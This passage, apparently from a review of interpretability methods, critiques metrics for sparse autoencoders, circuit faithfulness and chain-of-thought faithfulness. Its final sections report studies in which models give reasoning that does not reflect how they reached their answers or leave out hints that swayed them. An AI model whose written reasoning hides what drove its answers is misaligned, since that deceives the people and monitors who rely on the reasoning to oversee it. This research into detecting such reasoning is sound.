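In their other test, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the sparse autoencoder random. A sparse autoencoder has an *encoder*, which computes how strongly each latent fires, and a *decoder*, which holds each latent's direction. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder**: every latent keeps a random direction, and training only adjusts when the latents fire.
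- **Frozen encoder**: a random projection of the activation determines what triggers each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: the directions start out random, and training may turn them, but the cosine similarity between each direction and its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder trains freely.

They tested the baselines on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, both far smaller than a frontier model. Their main result is that the baselines nearly match trained dictionaries on autointerp (0.87 against 0.90 for trained dictionaries), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing measured by RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

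These pairs come from different baselines. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the pairs come from.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

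No baseline matches the trained dictionary in every column. The soft-frozen decoder also comes close on autointerp but loses some accuracy on sparse probing, and the frozen decoder does much worse on causal editing.

For each score, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen dictionaries 30 times, across both models, two designs and several ways of drawing the random numbers. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary, so those without a significant difference are weak evidence that the dictionaries are equal. Most of the gaps are real, though small enough that "nearly match" is a fair description.

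The causal editing results outside layer 12 are probably weak evidence about either kind of dictionary. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. In Llama-3-8B, trained dictionaries scored about 0.53 and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and was at chance on sparse probing, yet scored 0.485. Scores this close to 0.5 suggest that hardly any dictionary did the task well, so the test could not have shown an advantage for training.

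The soft-frozen decoder is also a questionable null control because it can learn a good deal. Its constraint lets a latent's direction drift to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature, so training can raise a latent's similarity to a feature to about 0.6 without breaking the constraint.

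Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match, but a latent may still respond strongly to a feature it can't match exactly. Tightening the constraint gives better evidence. When the minimum cosine similarity is 0.95, the largest possible alignment falls to about 0.31. Explained variance dropped from 0.79 to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores evidently depend little on how far training can turn the directions.

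### Scores that ignore the directions

Chanin damaged a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B in two ways and showed that some scores do not depend on the directions at all. The *permuted decoder* shuffles the directions among the latents, so every latent fires exactly as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The *matched random* dictionary has random weights and a threshold chosen so that about as many latents fire as in the original (125 on average).

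| Score | Original | Permuted decoder | Matched random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Autointerp and both versions of sparse probing give the permuted decoder the same score as the original, within noise, because they depend only on when each latent fires. They therefore can't support claims about a latent's direction, such as that adding it to the activations would make the model express the concept. The other three scores drop sharply, although the drop in TPP is weaker evidence because that score is very noisy. RAVEL falls well below 0.5 here, probably because a scrambled reconstruction also disrupts the facts that the edit should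 leave unchanged.

Sparse probing depends only on the encoder, and the frozen decoder's encoder is fully trained, so the frozen decoder is not a null control for this score. The frozen encoder is much closer to one. With five latents it reached an accuracy of 0.73, against 0.85 for the trained dictionary, close to Chanin's 0.74 and 0.86. Two separate experiments thus put the floor for this score at about 0.74, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

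The score depends heavily on which accuracy is treated as zero. If 0.5 is zero and 1 is perfect, Chanin's original dictionary scores $(0.858-0.5)/0.5 = 0.72$. If the matched random dictionary's accuracy is zero instead, the original scores $(0.858-0.744)/(1-0.744) = 0.45$. Chanin warns that someone who saw only the random dictionary's accuracy might mistake that dictionary for a weak but meaningful sparse autoencoder.

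### Ranking despite a high floor

A metric with a high floor can still rank dictionaries correctly, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them. Sparse probing has a high floor on Gemma-2-2B, yet on synthetic data it put dictionaries in roughly the right order. SCR gives both damaged dictionaries a score of about zero, as a good metric should, but with 500 ablated latents it ranked synthetic dictionaries nearly backwards. A null control tests whether a high score is evidence of the property being measured, but it provides little information about whether a somewhat higher score is evidence of more of that property.

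The floor must be the same for all the dictionaries in a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate sparse probing scores, since among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. If so, a large dictionary could outscore a small one without recovering features any better. They recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside every new design, with the same data and several random seeds, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each score. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but in the later version they conclude only that current metrics aren't enough to certify that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

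Other researchers have looked for a measure on which random networks score lower, such as whether separate training runs find the same latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high autointerp scores for sparse autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, as Heap and colleagues found for Pythia. But the latents from the random network did not recur when training started from a different random seed, so reproducibility distinguished the trained network from the random one, which autointerp had failed to do.

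In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu compared the similarity of directions learned in different runs with the similarity expected from random dictionaries. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data. Agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to a cosine similarity of 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries. Liu found the same delay in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found that a dictionary trained on Gemma-2-2B explained 80% of the variance after a twentieth of its training, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Some trained dictionaries may therefore resemble random ones partly because their training stopped too early.

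Two runs can agree closely even when both recover features poorly. For example, feature absorption may lead both runs to learn a latent that merges "golden retriever" with "dog", and this match will raise the reproducibility score.

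## Circuit faithfulness scores in constructed and pretrained models

Circuits raise the same problem as sparse autoencoders. Researchers can check faithfulness, the main score for circuits, against the known circuits in the InterpBench models before using it on pretrained models, whose correct circuits are unknown.

### Scoring a circuit

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task behind the well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes GPT-2 small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, with about 32,000 edges that carry one component's output to a later component's input. Researchers score a circuit, here a subset of those edges, in three steps:

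1. Run the intact model on a prompt and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace the signal on every edge outside the circuit. The remaining components still compute as usual from whatever they receive.
3. Compare the two sets of probabilities, and average the result over many prompts.

Step 2 can use zero ablation, mean ablation or *resampling*, which uses the signals from another prompt. Some researchers pick another prompt with a different answer, for instance by swapping the names, and call this counterfactual ablation.

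A common choice for step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_y p_M(y)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y)}{p_C(y)}$$

Here $p_M(y)$ and $p_C(y)$ are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit assign to token $y$. If the model assigns 0.9 to "Anna" and 0.1 to "Tom", and the circuit assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. A perfect match gives zero, and faithfulness is the negative of the average divergence. Khadka rescales it to $1 - \mathrm{KL}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence with every edge replaced. A perfect circuit then scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

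Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a ratio instead:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the counterfactual one, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −2 for the empty circuit, then $f = 5/6 \approx 0.83$. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if it scores above 85%, so this one falls just short. The ratio exceeds 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

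Because $f$ depends on the size of the circuit, Mueller and colleagues compute it at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well, including those that score above 1. The area between the curve and 1, called the *circuit-model distance* (CMD), is zero if circuits of every size behave exactly like the model.

A faithful circuit may still leave out a backup mechanism, so *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds a completeness score. To measure it, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the behaviour should disappear.

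### What the remaining components receive

Step 2 isolates the circuit, but it also changes the circuit's inputs. Suppose a component in the circuit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-2)$, where $a = 1$ comes from inside the circuit and $b$ comes from outside. If $b$ is 2 on every prompt, the component outputs 1 in the intact model. Mean ablation and resampling leave $b$ at 2, but zero ablation changes the output to 0, so the circuit fails even though it contains everything that distinguishes one prompt from another.

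Now suppose $b$ is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, so the component outputs 0 or 2. Mean ablation sets $b$ to 2, so the component outputs 1 on every prompt, a value it never outputs in the intact model. Resampling produces realistic values, but they are wrong on half of the prompts.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists the known objections that mean ablation can push a model into unfamiliar states, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation the model relies on. The paper still defends the method, partly because circuits found with it are much more complete than those found by patching in activations from other prompts.

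### When the worse circuit scores higher

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether these altered inputs can make a worse circuit score higher. They used ten InterpBench models with known circuits and four tasks whose circuits in pretrained models have been published. Three of the tasks run on GPT-2 small: IOI, Greater-Than (completing "from 1812 to 18" with a later year) and Acronym (predicting the letters of an acronym). The fourth, Docstring (completing a Python function's documentation), runs on a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs.

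Each candidate circuit is a known or published circuit with some of its edges swapped for edges outside it (in Acronym, attention heads are swapped instead). The swaps range from a single edge to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions at each level. All candidates for a task are the same size, so size can't explain differences in their scores.

Geng and colleagues decided which of two circuits was better by running both on 100 new prompts, again with resampled signals outside the circuit. They counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the year was late enough. A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the higher agreement has the lower faithfulness.

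Under resampling, the KL score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of candidate pairs in the pretrained tasks. Other replacements usually raised this rate, but by very different amounts. On Greater-Than, it rose from 4.4% under resampling to 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit had 26 percentage points less agreement on average. On IOI, the rate was higher under mean ablation (24.7%) than under zero ablation (19.5%).

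Random swaps are artificial, so Geng and colleagues also compared circuits from four real discovery methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps to improve the estimate. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps a removal if the output barely changes. Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges. On the pretrained models' tasks under resampling, the score misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

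Most of these mistakes were small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. With 100 prompts and three resampled runs of each, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300, which may well be noise. EAP-IG's high misranking rate may partly be due to its circuits being similar and therefore hard to rank.

To test whether the replaced signals cause the wrong order, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery outputs, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points and the same wrong order on two sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals to a random subset of the components whose signals had been replaced, then scored both circuits again. They tried up to 50 subsets per pair and counted a success only if the same restoration also corrected the order on the second set of prompts. They succeeded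 for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the edge groups was enough, typically the edges into a single component.

The experiment is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong order. The 96% figure is less informative, because with 50 tries per pair a similar search might also find restorations that reverse correct rankings. Geng and colleagues add that a restored signal may contain information that the circuit would not have computed itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnostic, not as a better score.

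### The same scores in both kinds of model

The results of Geng and colleagues also indicate what a researcher would have concluded from the constructed models alone. The table gives the median misranking rate across tasks for pairs of edited candidates, calculated from the study's task-level counts. The last two columns count only misrankings that lose at least 5 points of agreement, as a share of all pairs.

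| Replacement | InterpBench, median | Pretrained, median | InterpBench, costly mistakes | Pretrained, costly mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Mean | 4.4% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| Zero | 24.5% | 26.7% | 23.2% | 21.0% |

Both the InterpBench and pretrained results support avoiding zero ablation. Mean ablation misranks about one pair in 23 in InterpBench but typically about one in six in the pretrained tasks, so a researcher who had only the InterpBench results might accept it as nearly as safe as resampling. Leaving out near-ties removes the difference between constructed and pretrained models for resampling, but not for mean ablation.

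The training of InterpBench models may explain this, because it pushes components outside the circuit towards a constant output, which mean ablation preserves. Ordinary pretraining does not push components towards constant outputs in this way. If so, the contrast should be clearest for pairs that include the known or published circuit, and it is. For those pairs, mean ablation has a lower median misranking rate than resampling in InterpBench (0.8% against 1.9%) but a higher one in the pretrained tasks (14.9% against 5.1%).

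However, the pretrained results cover only four tasks on two small models. Under mean ablation, four of the ten InterpBench models have a higher misranking rate for candidate pairs than Greater-Than, and one of them reaches 21.6%. An exact rank test on the fourteen task rates gives p = 0.05 for mean ablation and p = 0.04 for resampling, but even these values assume that the three GPT-2 tasks are independent, though they share a model.

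The pairs may also differ in difficulty. Swapping 75% of the edges reduces agreement to 10% or less in most InterpBench models, but only to 48% on IOI. Candidates that are further apart are easier to rank, which would lower the InterpBench rates even if the score worked equally well in both. Geng and colleagues decline to attribute the difference to model size or to how the models were made.

The choice of formula in step 3 also does not carry over well from constructed to pretrained models. For circuits from the discovery methods under resampling, Geng and colleagues also tried the difference in logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) between correct and incorrect answers. In InterpBench, logit difference misranked 21.7% of pairs, against 8.7% for KL, so a researcher relying on those results would have rejected it. In the pretrained tasks, it misranked 16.4%, against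 18.0% for KL.

### Agreement in answers and agreement in mechanism

The main objection to these results is that Geng and colleagues judged circuits by their agreement under resampling, which is not ground truth about the mechanism and favors resampling over the other replacements. A high misranking rate for mean ablation could partly reflect disagreement with resampling, without showing which is right. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a different order, though it ranks attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task instead of comparing whole circuits. When heads were ablated one at a time, mean replacement gave the best ranking (0.75), followed by resampling (0.69) and zero (0.60).

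Agreement also ignores information that the KL divergence uses. Suppose the intact model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and one wrong answer 0.1. Circuit A gives the right answer 0.55 on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on 90% of prompts but gives the right answer only 0.45 on the rest. Circuit A has perfect agreement and an average divergence of 0.29, while circuit B has 90% agreement and an average divergence of 0.05. By the definition, this is a misranking with a loss of 10 points, although circuit B is arguably the better description of the model. Such differences can produce misrankings even if the replaced signals do no harm.

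InterpBench offers a partial check because researchers know the mechanism in each of its models. Agreement generally falls as Geng and colleagues replace more of the known circuit, which supports their standard. But in one model, replacing three quarters of the edges lowered average agreement only from 97% to 90%, so a circuit can lack most of the known mechanism and still score highly.

In nine of the ten InterpBench models, the known circuit also had lower average agreement than the circuits of the same size that EAP-IG found. In three of those models, EAP-IG found 85 different circuits, all with higher agreement than the known one. Under zero ablation, the known circuit had higher faithfulness than all 85, so each comparison is a misranking by the definition.

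These cases do not prove that zero ablation was right. Geng and colleagues ran the known circuits in their edge-based test by keeping every outgoing edge of each component, which expanded one model's circuit from 30 edges to 587. Another circuit of the same size could omit some of the useless edges and keep every edge that matters. They accept that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism. A stronger test would ignore answers and compare each candidate circuit with the edges the InterpBench program needs, but nobody could repeat it on the pretrained tasks.

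### Rankings of discovery methods

Even if a score's errors change between models, constructed models might still show which discovery method is best. MIB allows a rough comparison, because Mueller and colleagues ran the same methods for IOI on four pretrained models and on one model with a known circuit, trained as in InterpBench. They report CMD, computed with counterfactual ablation, for the pretrained models and AUROC for the known circuit. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it.

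| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Gemma-2 2B (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, steps on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, steps on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
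| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random importance | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Seven methods, all but those in the last two rows, have results for every model. The rank correlations of their scores are between 0.84 and 0.96 for pairs of pretrained models, and between 0.51 and 0.67 for the constructed model paired with each pretrained model. EAP-IG with steps on activations does well and node attribution does poorly in both the constructed and pretrained models, but the constructed model is a worse guide to how the methods rank in a pretrained model than another pretrained model is. With only seven methods, though, this difference could be due to chance.

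Some methods rank very differently on constructed and pretrained models. Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect directly instead of estimating it from gradients, is the best method on GPT-2 small but does worse than random importance scores on the constructed model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are replaced together. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors instead of intervening on the model, ties with a version of EAP-IG on the constructed model but does worse than random on Llama.

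The change of metric could explain some of this. EAP with mean ablation comes second on the constructed model, where researchers compare its edges with the true ones, but does much worse than ordinary EAP on GPT-2 small and Gemma. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with counterfactual ablation to do better on CMD, because CMD also uses counterfactual ablation. EAP with mean ablation may therefore find the right edges in both kinds of model and score poorly only where the metric uses a different ablation. Computing CMD on the constructed model would help separate the metric's effect from the model's.

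One constructed model is also a small sample. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares EAP and EAP-IG on 17 InterpBench models. The circuits found by EAP-IG differed from the true ones by an average of 2.98 edges, compared with 3.61 for EAP. On MIB's single constructed model, however, EAP does slightly better than the version of EAP-IG that takes steps on inputs.

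*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight newer circuit-discovery methods that three teams submitted to MIB, but lists no score on the constructed model for any of them. One submission, which traces whole paths instead of single edges, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task, so rankings can also change between pretrained models.

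If researchers compare the circuits themselves instead of the methods' scores, the result depends heavily on how they do it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary version of the model and from one in which 75% of the weights are zero, and compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each. They did not rank discovery methods or test pretrained language models.

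The two sets of heads had an overlap of 0.67, where 1 means identical sets, but this depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software chose among them in numerical order, which is the same in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Overlap was higher, at 0.78 to 0.80, between groups of connections extracted repeatedly from one model, but in the sparse model random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

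Coarser results were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting circuits, and got the same order when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. The order can stay the same even when the components in each circuit change, so a constructed model could be useful for predicting which circuits are larger even if it is unreliable for identifying which heads belong in them.

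The largest model in any of these comparisons of circuit scores is Llama-3.1 8B, and the largest in the misranking tests is GPT-2 small. Yin and colleagues also applied their method to Gemma-2 9B, but to select sparse autoencoder latents in a single layer, not to score a circuit. Mueller and colleagues found that exact edge patching takes too long as models grow, and that one mask-based method needs too much memory. Some methods that researchers can calibrate on small models are therefore already missing from the results at 2 billion parameters.

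## Chain-of-thought faithfulness scores across model sizes

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers used the best-known faithfulness score to compare models that differed more than 200-fold in size. They could check circuit scores on models with a known mechanism, but they had no such check for this score at the time.

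In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. They cut short a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning, or inserted a mistake into it, and counted how often the answer changed. They argued that if the answer rarely changed, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning. To compare model sizes, they used a score that takes less compute, counting how often a model's answers with and without the chain of thought differed. This score ranked their eight multiple-choice tasks in much the same order as the first two tests, but they had run those tests only on the largest model.

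The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of the eight tasks, answers changed most often at 13 billion parameters and less often in both smaller and larger models. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models seem to reason faithfully on a given task only at a certain capability level, and not above it. They acknowledged that they could not independently verify how the models reached their answers.

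Some of the fall in large models' scores is due to their high accuracy. On one set of easy science questions, the largest model's accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 96% without. It must therefore have given the same answer both times to at least 92% of the questions, so its score could not exceed 8%, however faithful its reasoning was.

### Small models that always chose the same letter

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same eight benchmarks and similar addition problems with three families of open models: Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), FLAN (77 million to 20 billion) and Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion). In Pythia, the score rose and then fell as before, but it peaked at about 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2 it mostly fell from the smallest model onwards.

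Small Pythia models often chose the same letter whatever the options were. Bentham and colleagues showed this by reordering the options between the two conditions and checking whether the model still chose the same option. The table shows their results on a set of harder science questions, mostly with four options.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed, same order | Answers changed, new order |
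|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 26% | 0% | 77% |
| Pythia 410M | 23% | 16% | 75% |
| Pythia 1B | 25% | 62% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 35% | 48% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% | 31% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77% | 23% | 25% |

By the original score, Pythia's reasoning is completely unfaithful at 70 million parameters and the most faithful in the table at 1 billion, although both models do no better than guessing. When the answer choices are reordered, this difference disappears, and the share of changed answers in every row is close to 100% minus the model's accuracy.

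Changing the order of the options confounds the effect of the new order with that of the reasoning, so Bentham and colleagues preferred a different correction. They divided the share of unchanged answers by $N$, the share of questions on which a model without a chain of thought picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, a model that always picks A scores $1/1 = 1$, and one that guesses at random scores $0.25/0.25 = 1$. A model that always knows the answer scores $1/0.25 = 4$, the most unfaithful result possible.

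After this correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, but the score closely tracked accuracy. Across models and tasks, $R^2$ (the share of variance that a straight line explains) rose from 0.025 to 0.74. The correction itself causes part of this rise, because $N$ falls as models start to choose by content. But $R^2$ was even higher, at 0.86, when Bentham and colleagues changed the order without dividing by anything. They advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

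### Two equally faithful models

A weak model may change its answer because its first answer was a guess, and a strong model may keep its answer because it could already solve the question. Suppose a small and a large model each answer 100 four-option questions, and for both models the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer on 80. The large model's reasoning can match even on questions it could answer without a chain of thought, because it may carry out the same steps internally.

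| Invented counts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches the computation | 80 | 80 |
| Knows the answer without writing | 20 | 92 |
| Guesses, and the guess happens to match the later answer | 20 | 2 |
| Guesses, and the answer changes | 60 | 6 |
| Faithfulness score | 60% | 6% |

If a model already knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, its expected score is

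$$(1-k)\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Faithfulness does not appear in this formula, so the score does not depend on it in this example. Lanham and colleagues' results on addition problems support this explanation, since models of the same size changed their answers less often on easier sums. But Bentham and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that large models store the needed knowledge in their weights.

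The large model's low score would be correct if the metric were meant to measure how much the model relies on the written text. But Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

Newer scores have a similar problem. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 large models, many of them at or near the frontier when tested. On school mathematics, a deletion changed the answer 4% to 9% of the time in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with an average of 55% in small models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters). This fits the idea that capable models need the text less, but capability can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was 88% for o4-mini, which is also good at mathematics.

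Basu and Chakraborty attribute such high rates to reinforcement learning training. Their evidence is partly circular, because they used Grok-4's behaviour to classify its reasoning mode as lacking this training. They also found that the score depends on the task. Deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time in invented film reviews with a single cue, and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted. A sentence can get a low score because another sentence contains the same information.

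### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

Another approach is to add something to the prompt that may change the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

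The acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young measured size by active parameters, those a model uses for each token, and found almost no relation with acknowledgement rate ($R^2 = 0.07$). In several of the models, only a small share of the parameters is active. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token. For the 11 models whose total size is public, Young's figures give an $R^2$ of 0.55 between acknowledgement rate and the logarithm of total parameters, with larger models acknowledging hints more often. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't support the conclusion that size is irrelevant.

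Acknowledgement also rises with accuracy across Young's 12 models, with a correlation of 0.69 (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9). Lanham and colleagues' score tends to fall as accuracy rises, so the two scores could rank the same models in opposite orders.

One score measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while Young's measures whether the reasoning mentions a particular influence. A model could mention a hint in reasoning that doesn't affect its answer, or rely heavily on reasoning that omits the hint. Young's score has the advantage that the researcher knows what the influence was, at least when the hint caused the model to switch answers.

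Sometimes a model switches to the hinted answer by chance, so it has no influence from the hint to report. A model that guesses among four options, independently each time, will do this in $\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{4} = 19\%$ of cases. Young's models answered 68% to 91% of the unhinted questions correctly, so their chance switches should be much rarer. But these switches are probably more common in the weaker models, which would lower those models' faithfulness rates. Counting switches to the other wrong answers would show how much this matters.

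Faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models, found that models acknowledged the hints in 82.6% of cases overall, compared with 69.7% when Sonnet was the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Sonnet and first under the second method. The wording of the hints may matter just as much. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 with less explicit hints, a different judging standard and possibly an earlier version of the model.

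*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a third construct, which is how much a model's explanation helps to predict its behaviour. The paper describes a "vanishing signal problem" that makes existing metrics unsuitable for frontier models. Across 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, a model's own explanations often helped to predict its behaviour. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This comparison is a useful control because a plausible explanation from any source might help with prediction.

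### Tests against known explanations

To validate any of these scores, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they know. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides more than 1,000 expert-labeled chains of thought from four models and uses them to compare eleven detection methods. Because experts can tell when a chain of thought doesn't support its answer but not what the network computed, their labels aren't ground truth in the way a compiled program is.

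Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, came closer by changing the facts stored in a model. They gave one copy the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random guessing would do half the time.

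Of seven metrics tested on four tasks in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 on every task in both models, and three of its eight scores were not significantly different from 0.5. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no metric did significantly better than chance. The table shows how often five chain-of-thought metrics gave the faithful explanation the better score on the fact-checking task.

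| Metric | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Compare which input words matter for answer and reasoning (CC-SHAP) | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The first metric works well in Qwen but does worse than chance in Gemma, although the models are of similar size and the task is the same. A researcher who had validated it on Qwen would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models may be reacting to how unusual the altered text is. They also tried four metrics on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size.

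The ground truth here depends on whether the model accepted the false information. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on an analogy task, so the analogy results are unreliable. The main experiments also used prewritten explanations rather than the models' own reasoning.

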